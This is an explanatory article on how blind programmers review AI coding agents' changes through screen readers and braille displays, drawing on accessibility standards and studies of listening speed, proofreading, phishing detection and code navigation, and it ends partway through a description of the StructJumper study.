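# What screen-reader review of code and text shows about human oversight of AI

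## Screen readers, braille displays and checking an AI's work

A coding agent is an AI system that plans a programming task, edits files and runs commands over several steps. Someone then has to judge its work. Blind programmers do this with a screen reader, software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. They control it with keyboard commands.

Suppose a blind programmer has asked Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to change how a program retries failed downloads. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a window of plain text for typing commands. It has already changed two files, with permission, and has a change ready for a third. The terminal bell rings. A line beginning "Permission Required:" comes through the headphones, and the programmer listens to the proposed change line by line. Two of the lines are these:

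```
- if attempts > 3:
+ if attempts >= 3:
```

This is part of a diff, which shows the lines added, removed and changed between two versions of a file. The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. If the next line makes the program give up, it will now give up one attempt sooner, which may not be what the programmer wanted. The possible answers appear after the diff as a numbered list, and the programmer types a number and presses Enter.

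The download task is made up, but the rest is how the product works. Anthropic describes the bell, the spoken diff and the numbered answers in its documentation for Claude Code's screen reader mode, and Anthropic's *Use Claude Code CLI with a screen reader* gives the wording of the labels. A user may have to answer many such prompts in a single task. Microsoft says its own agent, Copilot, asks for confirmation before it runs a terminal command, then checks its edits for problems and repeats the process until it has resolved them.

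### How a screen reader works

A screen reader works mostly from a description that each program sends through an accessibility API, a channel provided by the operating system, rather than from the picture on the screen. *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2022), a draft from W3C, the consortium that writes the web's standards, lists what this channel carries: an item's role (button, checkbox), its name and value, temporary states such as "pressed", events such as text changes, the actions available to the user, the relations between items, and the text itself.

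On a web page, the browser builds this description as a second structure alongside the page, called the accessibility tree. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026) gives the example of a button with the name "OK" and the role button, which a screen reader speaks as "OK button" or perhaps "push-button OK". To find the name, the browser checks several places in a fixed order. It looks first for other text on the page that the web author has marked as the label, then for a label in the button's own code, then for the text inside the button, and uses the tooltip if all of those are empty.

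The accessibility tree and the picture on the screen can differ. Text that is off the edge of the screen, behind another object or at zero opacity stays in the tree, so a screen-reader user may hear words that no sighted person sees. An author can also mark visible text as hidden from assistive technology. Two people reviewing the same page, one by eye and one by ear, may therefore be reviewing different text.

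A screen reader user can listen to text continuously from the current position or move through it by line, word or character. NV Access' *NVDA 2026.1.1 User Guide* lists the commands for doing this in NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows. On a desktop keyboard, the commands for reading the previous, current or next line, word or character form a three-by-three grid on the number pad. Pressing the current-line key twice spells the line, and pressing it three times spells it with words such as Alpha, Bravo and Charlie. Pressing the current-character key three times gives the character's numeric code, which distinguishes characters that sound the same. A programmer who isn't sure whether they heard "greater than" or "greater than or equal to" can go through the line one character at a time.

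These keys move a reading position that is separate from the typing cursor, so a person can read earlier text without losing their place in what they were writing. By default, the reading position follows the typing cursor, and Claude Code moves that cursor back to the prompt every time it writes something new. The reading position can therefore jump to the bottom of the window while someone is halfway through an earlier diff. Anthropic tells NVDA users to press NVDA+6, which stops the reading position from following the cursor.

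Much of what a listener hears depends on the screen reader's settings. NVDA has a setting for how much punctuation it speaks, and WebAIM's *Designing for Screen Reader Compatibility*, a guide from a web accessibility organisation, warns web authors that their meaning has to be clear whether or not the user hears the punctuation. Code loses meaning when punctuation goes unspoken. At a low setting, for example, a listener may not hear the minus sign that marks a deleted line. Indentation has its own setting, which programmers have reason to turn on for a language such as Python, where the spaces at the start of a line determine whether it belongs to the "if" above it. NVDA can also beep instead of talking, which NV Access suggests for long terminal output when the user only cares that the text is still scrolling.

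NVDA uses two modes on web pages. Browse mode presents the page as one flat text that the user moves through with the arrow keys, and single keys become shortcuts: h jumps to the next heading, k to the next link, t to the next table. Focus mode passes nearly all keys to the control the user is on, so pressing h in a text box types an h. NVDA switches modes by itself when the user tabs into a control that needs typing, and can play a sound to mark the switch. For the code editor Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's *Accessibility* page advises NVDA users to stay in focus mode and use the editor's own shortcuts. The editor also has an Accessible View, which opens a chat reply or terminal output as text that the user can inspect character by character.

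None of these commands helps if the program never supplied the words. For example, a button may show only an icon that nobody has named. In *button containing img with no alt*, the testing company PowerMapper reports that a person using NVDA with Chrome hears "Button, unlabeled graphic", followed by a hint about fetching a missing description. The listener knows there is a button but can't tell whether it approves or discards the agent's change. NVDA can run text recognition on the image, which is useful when the image contains text but much less useful when it is a picture, such as a dustbin.

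### Braille displays

A braille display shows text as raised pins, usually one short line at a time. Each character position is a cell, whose pins move up and down to form the braille. Displays have 12 to 80 cells, according to Sight Advice FAQ's *What is a refreshable Braille display?* SNOW's *Refreshable Braille Display* says that even 80 cells hold only about one line of a computer screen. Displays with several lines would ease this limit, but their development has stalled, according to *Preferences and Opinions of Braille Users*, an article on the National Federation of the Blind's website.

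When the display works with a computer, its text comes from the screen reader, so everything above about roles, names and missing labels applies to braille as well. Space on the display is short, so NVDA abbreviates a button to "btn", a checkbox to "chk" and a second-level heading to "h2", and uses a small pattern of dots to show whether a box is ticked. Many readers also use contracted braille, which shortens common words and groups of letters, and NVDA can spell out the word under the cursor character by character.

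With one cell per character, a 100-character line of code has to be read in three parts on a 40-cell display, and the reader presses a button to bring up each new part. The two lines from the download example are only 18 and 19 characters long, so each fits on the display, but the reader still gets them one at a time and has to remember the first while reading the second. Unlike speech, though, a braille line stays in place under the reader's fingers.

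The braille display can follow the cursor or show whatever NVDA is speaking. NVDA's own messages also appear there and, depending on the settings, disappear after a few seconds. A reader whose hands are on the keyboard during those seconds can miss a status message about what a program is doing or what it needs from the user.

### What a sighted reviewer gets from the screen

A sighted programmer reviewing an agent's work in Visual Studio Code starts from a list of changed files. The programmer then sees highlighted edits inside the file, buttons to keep or undo each one, and diffs that can put the old and new versions side by side, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* explains that removals are red and additions green. The programmer can also see the shape of the indentation down the page, and a minimap at the edge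 shows the whole file in miniature.

A sighted reviewer takes in much of this without effort. One glance shows whether a change is four lines long or four hundred, or whether the agent has edited a settings file unrelated to the request. WebAIM compares using a screen reader to listening to an automated telephone menu, which never presents all its options at once. A sighted person tends to get the overview first and then look for details. A listener can ask for an overview, for instance by having NVDA list all the headings on a page, but has to know to ask, and still hears the list one item at a time.

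Some of what a code editor shows on screen has a counterpart in sound. Visual Studio Code's Accessible Diff Viewer puts changes into a single column, and the F7 key jumps from one difference to the next. The editor can also play a sound cue, a short non-speech sound, when the cursor reaches a line with an error or a breakpoint. Other visual features are lost in screen reader mode, which turns off the minimap and the folding of code sections.

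Sighted people don't always have the full display either. When the window is too narrow, the editor's automatic setting replaces the side-by-side view with an inline one, which shows changes in a single column. Even in a wide window, the list of pending edits can be incomplete. Microsoft warns that it covers only changes the agent made with supported editing tools, not files the agent altered by running a terminal command.

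### Checking an AI through a narrowed channel

Everything described so far is review, which means judging an output by reading or listening to it. A programmer who doubts the new retry rule could instead validate it by running the program against a server that always fails and counting the attempts. Validation means judging an output by running or testing it. In Visual Studio Code, the agent's pending edits are already on disk, so the programmer can run the tests on them before deciding whether to keep them.

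A reviewer can also make an indirect check, judging something through a substitute such as a test, another person's description or a second model's answer. Visual Studio Code's Rubber Duck feature, for example, has a different AI model criticise the first one's plans, code and tests. The categories overlap, since a test the programmer didn't write is both a validation and a substitute for reading the code. An indirect check is only as reliable as the substitute. If the agent wrote both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding may be in both.

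Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. The approval prompt in the download example is a small part of that. Oversight is becoming a larger part of programming. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as moving people from doing tasks themselves to supervising machines. Pressing 1 takes the same effort whether or not the person has understood the change, so the prompt provides oversight only if they have understood enough of it.

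A screen reader gives its user a narrowed channel, meaning one that conveys less of an output at once than a full screen does, or leaves some features out. Many sighted people also oversee AI through a narrowed channel. They may approve an agent's work on a phone or through a voice assistant while driving, or they may have a large monitor but ten times more output than anyone could read. Blind programmers have long done skilled work through such a channel, so they probably have something to teach people in these situations. But non-visual review may be an imperfect model for them, because blind programmers have years of practice, often at speech rates a beginner can't follow, that a driver using a voice assistant lacks.

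The answer depends on separating two kinds of difficulty that feel much the same to the person having them. Some come from the sense a person reads with. Speech arrives in sequence, so a listener can't take in two versions of a file at a glance, however good the software is. Others come from defective software, as with the button that has no name. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (Level A)*, which explains a rule in the web accessibility guidelines, treats a page as failing if it has a control without a name that software can read. A page also fails if a control's label is visible on the screen but missing from what the browser passes on, a fault that nobody could find by looking.

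A practical test of whether a difficulty comes from the software or from working by ear is whether a software update could remove it. In March 2026, Hinderer (2026) complained in *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue* that Claude Code drew its own cursor, which screen readers could not easily track, so people editing a prompt could not tell where in the text they were. That July, Anthropic's *Week 29 · July 13–17, 2026* (2026) announced a screen reader mode that keeps the terminal's real cursor where the user is typing. This was a change to the software, though a sighted observer might have concluded from the original problem that terminals are hard to use by ear. The mode still has gaps of the same sort. It announces a new permission mode, such as the one for accepting edits, when the user switches with a keyboard shortcut, but not when the user switches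 with a typed command.

The missing minimap is harder to classify. A listener can't use a miniature picture of a file, which is a limit of hearing. But a minimap also shows the programmer where things are and how long the file is, and a program could convey some of that in a spoken sentence or a few sounds. We can't tell from the definitions how much of the lost overview is due to hearing and how much to software that nobody has written yet.

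## What speech, braille and sight reveal in the same text

Speech, braille and sight differ in how much of an overview they give the reader. They also differ in speed, though speech is faster than many people expect.

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. People can follow synthetic speech faster than that. In *A Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, Bragg, Bennett and colleagues (2018) tested 453 volunteers online, using short recordings made with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. Participants picked the word they had heard from six rhyming words, answered simple yes-or-no questions and typed out sentences. Anyone who got a whole batch right, apart from small typing errors, moved on to a faster speed. The average top speed was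 334 words per minute for visually impaired participants and 297 for sighted ones. Six of the seven people who got everything right at VoiceOver's highest speed were blind.

This gap nearly disappeared in a larger follow-up, *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study* (Bragg et al., 2021), which kept the test online for a year. With 1,409 participants, the averages were 301 words per minute for visually impaired people and 297 for sighted people. The visually impaired group had grown from 143 to 268, but only seven of the newcomers described themselves as blind. More than half had low vision, and some of them may have had little practice with fast speech, so the 2018 figure is probably the better guide to blind listeners. Speed also varied with age among visually impaired people, with those under 45 typically the fastest in the study and those over 45 the slowest.

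These are top speeds for single words and short sentences, and a reviewer probably couldn't keep them up for an hour. *A Lingering Question Addressed* is more cautious, reporting that people's silent reading rate and their most efficient listening rate are very similar. Lang, Hofer and Winter describe reading braille as two to three times slower than sighted people's reading of print, which would be roughly 80 to 120 words per minute on Brysbaert's figure.

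None of these studies timed anyone reading code, so any reading time for a 400-line change is a rough estimate. Suppose each line has 30 characters after its indentation, six of them punctuation marks. Suppose also that every five characters count as a word, and that speaking the name of a punctuation mark takes as long as speaking a word. The reviewer reads the change once, from top to bottom, without stopping.

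| How the reviewer reads | Words in the change | Words per minute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By eye | 2,400 | 238 | 10 minutes |
| By speech, without punctuation | 1,920 | 301–334 | 6 minutes |
| By speech, with all punctuation | 4,320 | 301–334 | 13–14 minutes |
| By braille | 2,400 | 80–120 | 20–30 minutes |

Reading punctuation aloud more than doubles the listening time, so a listener in a hurry may turn it off and miss the operators. The braille figure leaves out the time needed to move the display from line to line, which takes at least 400 button presses in total. The figure for reading by eye is also misleading, because a sighted programmer can skim, skip the dull parts and slow down where something looks odd.

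### What stays and what disappears

Skimming works because the text stays where it is. A sighted reviewer who doubts a line can glance at the one above it. A listener has to remember the earlier line or go back and hear it again.

Most braille displays hold a line in place but show only one line at a time. The National Federation of the Blind's *Digital Braille Versus Paper Braille* explains that a fast reader on paper can start the next line with the left hand while the right hand finishes the current one. On a one-line display, the same reader has to reach the end of the line and press a button to read more.

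Even so, braille readers seem to understand a text about as well on a braille display as on paper. *The impact of presentation mode and technology on reading comprehension* tested 31 sighted and 34 blind people on scientific passages, asking them to answer questions in their own words. Blind participants scored 70.6% with paper braille, 69.7% with a braille display and 60.7% with a screen reader. The synthetic voice was probably not the main reason for the lower screen-reader score, since they scored only 61.9% when a voice actor read the passages. Sighted participants also did better with print (74.8%) than with a voice actor (69.7%).

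The study's hypothesis was that reading by eye or touch helps because it takes more physical engagement and mental effort than listening. Another possible explanation is that a reader can linger on a hard sentence. Following a text quickly is different from understanding it well, and the listening-rate tests checked understanding only with short, simple questions.

### A payment that nobody approved

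Suppose an agent has edited a program that handles payments. The program should log and send a payment only if someone has approved it. The agent's version is this:

```
for payment in payments:
    if payment.approved:
        log_payment(payment)
    send_payment(payment)
```

The last line should start with eight spaces, like the line above it, but it has lost four of them. It now lines up with the "if" and is outside its block, so the program logs only approved payments but sends every payment. The code is still valid Python, so no error message appears.

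A sighted reviewer can see that the last line is indented less than the one before it. They may still miss the change, but both lines are visible, so they can compare them without relying on memory.

With indentation reporting off and punctuation on, a listener hears something like this:

```
for payment in payments colon
if payment dot approved colon
log underscore payment left paren payment right paren
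send underscore payment left paren payment right paren
```

The incorrectly indented program sounds exactly the same as the correct one. Listening more carefully doesn't help, because the screen reader doesn't speak the indentation. The listener would have to suspect an indentation error and check for it, for example by moving the cursor to find where the line starts.

With indentation reporting on, a screen reader that announces each change of level would produce this:

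```
for payment in payments colon
4 space if payment dot approved colon
8 space log underscore payment left paren payment right paren
4 space send underscore payment left paren payment right paren
```

In the correct program, the screen reader would not announce the last line's indentation, because it would match the line before. The only audible sign of the bug is therefore "4 space". To recognize the mistake, the listener has to remember that the "if" was also at "4 space", which is easy in a four-line program and much harder when sixty lines separate the two.

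A diff gives the listener another clue. If the agent only moved the line, the listener hears "minus" and the line, then "plus" and the same words again. An experienced listener could infer that the difference is in something the screen reader isn't speaking.

On a 40-cell braille display that keeps leading spaces, the faulty line appears as four blank cells followed by 21 characters. The line before it began with eight blank cells. A reader who checks the left edge of each line can feel that the text now starts earlier, without any special announcement. But they have to remember where the previous line began, because the display no longer shows it.

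### Which mistakes each channel hides

Whether speech, braille or sight reveals a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. The table applies to a screen reader that reads whole lines at its ordinary settings and a braille display that shows one line.

| Mistake | Sight | Speech | Braille |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong indentation | Exposes it at a glance | Hides it unless reporting is on | Exposes it, one line at a time |
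| Missing punctuation or wrong operator | Exposes it, but the mark is small | Hides it at low punctuation settings | Exposes it, since each mark has its own dots |
| Homophone or sound-alike misspelling | Exposes it | Hides it until the listener spells the word | Exposes it |
| Misspelling that changes the sound | Exposes it, though readers often skate over it | Often makes it obvious | Exposes it |
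| Extra zero in a long number | Exposes it to a reader who counts | Exposes it if the voice says "ten million", less so digit by digit | Exposes it to a reader who counts |
| Odd capitals | Exposes them at a glance | Mostly hides them | Exposes them if the display marks capitals |
| Odd colours or fonts | Exposes them at a glance | Mostly hides them | Mostly hides them |

A sighted reader can mistake one character for another that looks like it, or miss a character that doesn't display. Speech and braille reveal these characters only if the screen reader conveys the difference.

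Speech isn't always the weakest channel. When a screen reader speaks 10000000 as "ten million", the listener doesn't have to count the zeros. A misspelling such as "paymnet" may sound wrong immediately, while a sighted reader who expects "payment" can read past it.

Many people who use braille at work value the detail it gives them. In *Advantages of Using Refreshable Braille Devices at Work*, McDonnall, Boydstun and Steverson (2026) surveyed 110 people who used these devices in their jobs. Four in five said one reason they used braille was easy access to details about large numbers and spelling, and 55.5% said the same of formatting and paragraph settings. When asked where braille helped most compared with speech alone, 45.5% named a proofreading or editing task and 10% coding or testing. These are the opinions of people who already use braille at work, 90% of whom called themselves proficient,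 and the survey didn't measure how many errors they caught.

### Proofreading by ear

Nobody seems to have given the same faulty text to people reading by eye, by ear and in braille and counted the errors each group found. The closest study compared blind and sighted people who were all listening. Hong, Vaing and colleagues (2020), in *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, asked 12 blind screen-reader users and 12 sighted people to dictate messages to a phone with a blank screen. The phone transcribed each message, with some mistakes, and read the text back once at 175 words per minute. Participants then reported anything that differed from what they had said.

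Blind participants identified 42% of the errors in short messages and sighted participants 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. In messages of around 50 words, both groups found only about a quarter of the errors. One blind participant remembered mistakes at the beginning and the end, but said that "anything in the middle was fuzzy".

Some errors were nearly impossible to hear. Across both groups, participants identified none of the five apostrophe errors, such as "doctors" for "doctor's", and 4 of the 11 homophones. They also identified only 161 of the 359 errors that sounded different from the original words, so similar sounds explain only part of the problem. The rest probably involves memory and attention, since a listener has to hold an error in mind while the voice keeps reading. Participants were better at noticing missing words (27 of 46) than extra ones (9 of 51).

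Participants didn't realise how many errors they were missing. Blind participants said in only 9 of their 360 short trials that they were unsure they had found every error, and sighted participants were almost as confident. The software got only about 4% of words wrong, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this reliability may have made people less vigilant.

Experience with a screen reader may help people find errors even if this experiment did not show it. The blind participants were 50 years old on average and the sighted ones 22, and Bragg and colleagues found that listening speed falls with age among visually impaired people, so the age difference could have hidden an advantage from practice. Participants could also listen only once, whereas a screen-reader user would normally go back over a doubtful line and have words spelled out. In an earlier study that Hong and colleagues cite,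 blind people spent 80% of their dictation time reviewing and editing. The 42% is best taken as the result of a single hearing, and a skilled blind reviewer with the usual screen-reader commands would probably do better.

Sighted people also miss many errors when they proofread only by listening to text-to-speech. In earlier research by Hong and a colleague, they missed about half the errors in their dictated text at 200 words per minute. They did better when the software spoke more slowly or added pauses, which suggests that some errors are missed because of how the software delivers the words.

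Sound can still help someone who is also looking. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) describes an experiment that compared reading silently, reading aloud and reading in a deliberately awkward font, and recommends reading aloud. People who read aloud also see the page and have to say each word, so the experiment doesn't show how well a machine voice works on its own. Even silent proofreading seems to involve sound. In three experiments, Harris (2016) found that people reading for meaning caught spelling errors more reliably in stressed syllables than in unstressed ones.

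### Judging deceptive emails

Studies of phishing emails, which trick people into giving away money or information, are a useful comparison with proofreading because proofreaders know there may be errors, while people working through an inbox usually aren't looking for any. The studies also show how reviewers decide which parts of a text to listen to.

In *Investigating Phishing Threats in the Email Browsing Experience of Visually Impaired Individuals*, Khan, Atique and Javed (2024) recruited 11 screen-reader users in Pakistan and analysed the results of ten. Participants played the head of a regional electricity company catching up on email after a holiday. Four of the ten emails in the inbox were phishing, but participants believed the study was about accessibility. Eight participants spotted at least one phishing email, one spotted three, and nobody spotted all four.

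Several clues depended on spelling. One email came from the "Fedral Bord of Revenew", and another from an address beginning "doonaughtreply", which a screen reader pronounces much like "do not reply". Participants who relied on whole words and sentences missed these clues. One participant read an email character by character and noticed that it used "u" and "ur" for "you" and "your", but said this would take too long for everyday email. Another said that screen-reader speech is usually so fast that spelling mistakes are hard to hear.

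The most successful deception, which had little to do with spelling, was an email in which the participant's supposed boss asked for an urgent and discreet payment. All ten participants agreed to pay, even though the message was entirely in capital letters and came from an address full of random characters. They had heard the boss's name and skipped the address, which the screen reader could have read to them. The study had no sighted group, so we can't tell how many sighted people would also have trusted the name.

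An older study is more favourable. Blythe, Petrie and Clark (2011), in *F for Fake*, interviewed blind users because they expected them to be especially vulnerable, but found that they had robust strategies based on careful reading. They interviewed only eight people, and people tend to stop reading carefully when their inbox is full. The two studies are still compatible, because a screen-reader user can find a great deal in a suspicious email if something makes them slow down.

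Screen-reader users can miss a warning if it is in a part of the page they skip. In *Design and Evaluation of Inclusive Email Security Indicators*, Yu, Ashok and colleagues watched how screen-reader users encountered warnings in Gmail. Many used keyboard shortcuts to skip the row of links and buttons at the top of an email and go straight to the message. In Gmail's standard view, seven of eight users missed a warning icon at the top of one email, and six of eight missed it on another. None missed a warning banner at the start of the message itself.

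Yu and colleagues then built a version that rang a bell, spoke a short alert and let the user open the full warning with a shortcut. They tested it against Gmail's design with 20 new participants, comparing the first round of emails each person read. Nine of the 11 people who started with the new design noticed all four warnings, and none of the nine who started with Gmail's design did. The result shows that people can notice these warnings by ear, but Gmail had put some of the originals in a place that screen-reader users sensibly skip.

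The participants knew that some emails might carry warnings, and they were using a remote computer and someone else's account. Sharevski and Zeidieh wanted to see more natural behaviour, so in *Assessing Suspicious Emails with Banner Warnings Among Blind and Low-Vision Users* they studied 21 people using their own email. Sharevski (2024) notes in the slides that a gap in the speech can itself arouse suspicion. When the screen reader read out neither the sender nor the attachment, the silence became a sign that the email was "super phishy". The inference is sensible, but badly made software produces the same silence in honest emails.

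### Braille displays with several lines in 2026

A display with several lines would give a braille reader some of the overview that one-line displays lack. Several such displays are now on the market, according to Mosen (2026), who compares two of them in *Two Displays, Two Philosophies*. *Preferences and Opinions of Braille Users* had earlier described their development as stalled. The Monarch has ten lines of 32 cells, runs its own applications and costs about $15,000. The Dot Pad X costs about $6,000, needs a phone, tablet or computer to supply the text, and shows 20 cells per line when people use its main area for reading. A traditional one-line display with 80 cells costs $9,000 or more.

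Bristol Braille's *The Canute 360* describes another option, a braille display with nine lines of 40 cells that keeps the white space of the printed page. The company says its newer Canute Scientific costs $6,195 to $9,995. Smaller one-line displays can cost much less. McDonnall and colleagues put mid-price models at about $1,600 to $7,000 and a few basic ones under $1,000.

All four lines of the payment program would fit on a Monarch at once, since the longest is 28 cells. A reader could run a finger down the left edge and feel that the last line starts further left, much as a sighted reader sees it. On a Dot Pad X, each of the four lines would be too long for a single row. Davert (2026), in *Reading Beyond the Line*, reviewed the Dot Pad X after decades of using one-line displays and found that paragraph breaks and indentation "stood out naturally beneath my fingers". This is one experienced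 reader's impression of documents, and nobody seems to have tested whether programmers catch more errors when they can read several lines at once.

The Monarch and the Dot Pad X have a drawback for following an agent while it works. Mosen explains that their cells can't change while a finger rests on them, so they don't suit text that has to be monitored in real time. The reader has to lift their hands briefly to get the new text.

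The extra lines also help only if the screen reader treats them as separate lines. In an August post in the forum thread *Monarch by humanware and American printing house for the blind*, Roth (2025) complained that NVDA treated another multi-line display, the Orbit Slate, as one longer line. A display used that way gives the reader more braille but no left edge to run a finger down, so the faulty payment line is no easier to find than before. McDonnall and colleagues say the Monarch does support multi-line output from NVDA and JAWS, another Windows screen reader.

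## How blind programmers inspect code

Most research on how blind programmers read, search and debug code predates AI assistants, so it describes what they can do with only a screen reader and an editor. They seem to understand a short piece of code about as well as sighted programmers do, but finding the right piece in a long file and working out what surrounds it takes them much more effort.

### Understanding a short method

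In Java and similar languages, programmers divide code into methods, which are named blocks that each do one job. Here is a small one:

```
double total(Order order) {
    double sum = addPrices(order);
    return sum + shippingFor(order);
}
```

The first line is the signature, which gives the method's name, its inputs and the type of value it returns. The lines inside the braces are the body. The body contains two invocations, addPrices and shippingFor, which are calls to methods defined elsewhere.

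In *A Comparison of Program Comprehension Strategies by Blind and Sighted Programmers*, Armaly, Rodeghero and McMillan (2017) asked which of these parts people attend to when they read a method to summarise it. An eye tracker can measure this for sighted readers, and Rodeghero, McMillan and colleagues had published an eye-tracking study of programmers in 2014. For a listener, the nearest equivalent is how long the screen reader spends on each part and how often the person goes back to it. The two measures don't match perfectly, because a sighted reader can jump straight to the last line, while someone listening line by line has to pass through everything before it.

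Armaly and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the areas of code that blind and sighted programmers treated as important. Both groups prioritized signatures and understood the code well. Gandhi (2025), in *HACI*, a thesis on programming tools for visually impaired students, notes that blind programmers in the same study paid less attention to invocations than sighted programmers did. That would make sense if following a call to another method and then finding the way back is harder by ear.

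A small study can easily miss a real difference between two groups and report "no statistically significant difference." A difference counts as significant if a gap at least that large would rarely occur by chance between two groups that were really the same. If a study compared ten blind and ten sighted programmers, and the true difference between the groups was half a standard deviation, which most researchers would call moderate, it would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to four in five would take about 64 people in each group. To show that two groups are about equal, researchers need a different test, in which they decide beforehand how big a difference would matter and then check that the data rule out a difference that large.

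The study tested for a disadvantage among blind programmers reading code and didn't find one, but this doesn't prove that they read code as well as sighted programmers. The result is still of some use to blind programmers looking for work, since Armaly and colleagues say that employers unfamiliar with the idea of blind programmers may feel unsure about hiring them.

A bigger reservation is that the code was short. Gandhi points out that the methods had at most 22 lines and that participants had no time limit. A fast listener could hear 22 lines in well under a minute, so they could easily replay the whole method several times. Even the sighted baseline may depend on the length of the code and the setting. When researchers later tracked the eyes of 18 developers in an ordinary editor, with methods of any size and the rest of the code available, they found that the developers looked at the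 body more than the signature.

Practice also matters, because blind programmers have usually spent years listening to code and sighted programmers haven't. Separating the effect of practice from the effect of using hearing instead of sight requires a different study design, such as having sighted programmers work by audio alone, as *ToPSen* (Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah, 2025) did.

### What gets in the way

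Albusays and Ludi surveyed 69 developers online for *Eliciting Programming Challenges Faced by Developers with Visual Impairments* (2016). They describe all 69 as blind, but 12 said they could see with corrective lenses. Another 29 were totally blind, and 25 could perceive only light and shadow. All 69 used a screen reader, and 30 also used a braille display. People forwarded the survey to others they knew, so the sample may not be typical, and the open questions produced descriptions of problems rather than counts.

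The follow-up was more detailed. For Albusays, Ludi and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Interviews and Observation of Blind Software Developers at Work*, 28 blind developers shared their screens over Skype or Google Hangouts and demonstrated how they worked, with their own tools. All were men, aged 22 to 52, with at least five years' experience. These are the difficulties they reported most often:

| Difficulty | Developers, out of 28 |
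|---|---|
| Debugging | 24 |
| Having to move line by line | 23 |
| Indentation | 22 |
| Nested code, especially beyond three levels | 20 |
| Getting back to an earlier position | 18 |
| Locating errors | 14 |
| Telling which block a line belongs to | 14 |
| Making out individual characters | 10 |
| Using autocomplete | 9 |

The counts show how many people had a problem, not how much time they lost or how many errors it caused. They also combine problems caused by the limits of hearing with problems caused by defects in software. Debugging is at the top largely because of software defects. A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program and look at its values, but most debuggers didn't pass those values to the screen reader, which could have read them aloud as, for example, "attempts equals 3".

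Indentation was also mostly a software problem. Developers complained of hearing "space, space, space, space" instead of "four spaces", and NVDA's indentation setting now gives the shorter version. Having to move line by line is closer to a real limit of listening, though software can still offer better places to jump to. Bookmarks would solve much of the difficulty of getting back to an earlier position, even though it seems like a memory problem, and 86% of the 28 developers wanted them.

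### Workarounds

All 28 developers preferred plain text editors, such as Notepad++, to integrated development environments (IDEs), which combine an editor with a debugger and many other tools. They knew they were giving up those tools, but the pop-ups and panels that make an IDE productive for a sighted programmer were often silent or confusing with a screen reader. In the earlier survey, however, 31 of the 69 respondents used Eclipse and 28 used Microsoft's Visual Studio, both IDEs. Some people probably use an IDE because their job or course requires it and go back to a text editor when they have the choice.

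Without a usable debugger, developers add print statements, which are lines that make the program report what it is doing. Someone unsure about the retry rule in the download program could put this line just before the "if":

```
print("attempts is", attempts)
```

The program then prints the number each time it reaches that point. This is validation, and it doesn't depend on hearing the difference between ">" and ">=". But the programmer has to run the code, which is a bad idea if it sends real payments, and then read the output. *Enabling BLV Developers with LLM-driven Code Debugging* (2024) notes that even scrolling through error messages in a terminal is a challenge with a screen reader, so a programmer who prints too much still has a long text to read.

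Blind programmers usually search code instead of skimming it. *StructJumper* (Baker, Milne and Ladner, 2015) summarises Mealin and Murphy-Hill's interviews with eight blind developers, who searched for common words such as "public", "private" and "if" to get a sense of how a file was organised. They also read documentation to find out what methods a program contained, which works only if someone has written it properly. Several of the 28 observed developers left comments in the code as landmarks to search for, but removed them before sighted colleagues saw the file because they found the comments embarrassing.

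Blind developers keep a second window open for notes so they don't lose their place in the code. One respondent to Albusays and Ludi's survey used it to list method names, variable names and things to fix. Others copy a block of code into the second window, edit it there and paste it back, so the cursor in the main file stays where they left it. A sighted programmer can get much the same benefit by scrolling without moving the cursor.

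Some programmers read code by both sound and touch. One respondent listened to code first, then used a braille display for detail and punctuation. Eight of the 28 observed developers had braille displays, which were especially useful for feeling indentation in Python. Others wrote screen-reader scripts to count the spaces and speak the total. These two methods suggest that some of the interviewees had found a feasible way to understand whitespace in languages such as Python, although Gandhi writes that they had none.

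Developers could also check code indirectly by asking a sighted colleague for a quick overview, but most of the 28 avoided this because they were embarrassed about how long their tasks took.

A programmer in the study by Baker and colleagues found spoken punctuation annoying, so they kept it switched off all the time and worked out where the braces must be by reading the code repeatedly. This takes skill and probably works well on correct code, but it is risky for reviewers because they infer the structure the code should have. In the faulty payment program, the line that sends the money belongs inside the "if" block, so a reviewer who infers the structure from the meaning is likely to assume the line is there and not notice that the agent moved it.

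### A tree in place of the indented page

StructJumper, an Eclipse add-on built by Baker and colleagues, gives a listener the code's structure directly by turning a Java file into a tree. Each class, method, "if" or loop is a node, and whatever is nested inside it becomes its children. The tool groups lines that don't start a new level of nesting at the ends of the branches.

A programmer moves through the tree with the arrow keys. Up and Down move between items at the same level, Right moves to the first item inside the current one, and Left moves to the item that contains it. The programmer can therefore go through the methods of a long file one by one without hearing their contents. The add-on also reorders the screen reader's speech to put the useful part first, so the listener can recognize a wrong method from one word. For a method called subtract, the listener hears "subtract", then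 the inputs, and later modifiers such as "public".

A programmer can also use the tree to check a single line. Suppose StructJumper worked on the payment program, which is in Python rather than Java. With the cursor on the line that sends the payment, the programmer would press Ctrl+F7 to switch to the tree, C to find the current line in it, and Left to hear what contains that line. They would hear the "for" loop, when the line should be inside the "if". Pressing Ctrl+F7 again would return them to the same place in the editor. The check would take only four key presses, but the programmer would have to think of making it, and the bug sounds exactly like correct code.

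Seven blind programmers tried StructJumper on unfamiliar files of 600 to 800 lines. They had up to 15 minutes to explore each file, roughly enough to hear it once at high speed with the punctuation off. Then they did three tasks with the tool on one file and three similar tasks without it on another. In two tasks of each set, they had to find the code responsible for something, such as adding the text to each slice of a pie chart. Only one of these two questions contained words they could search for. In the third task, they had to determine which conditions must be true for a particular deeply nested line to run.

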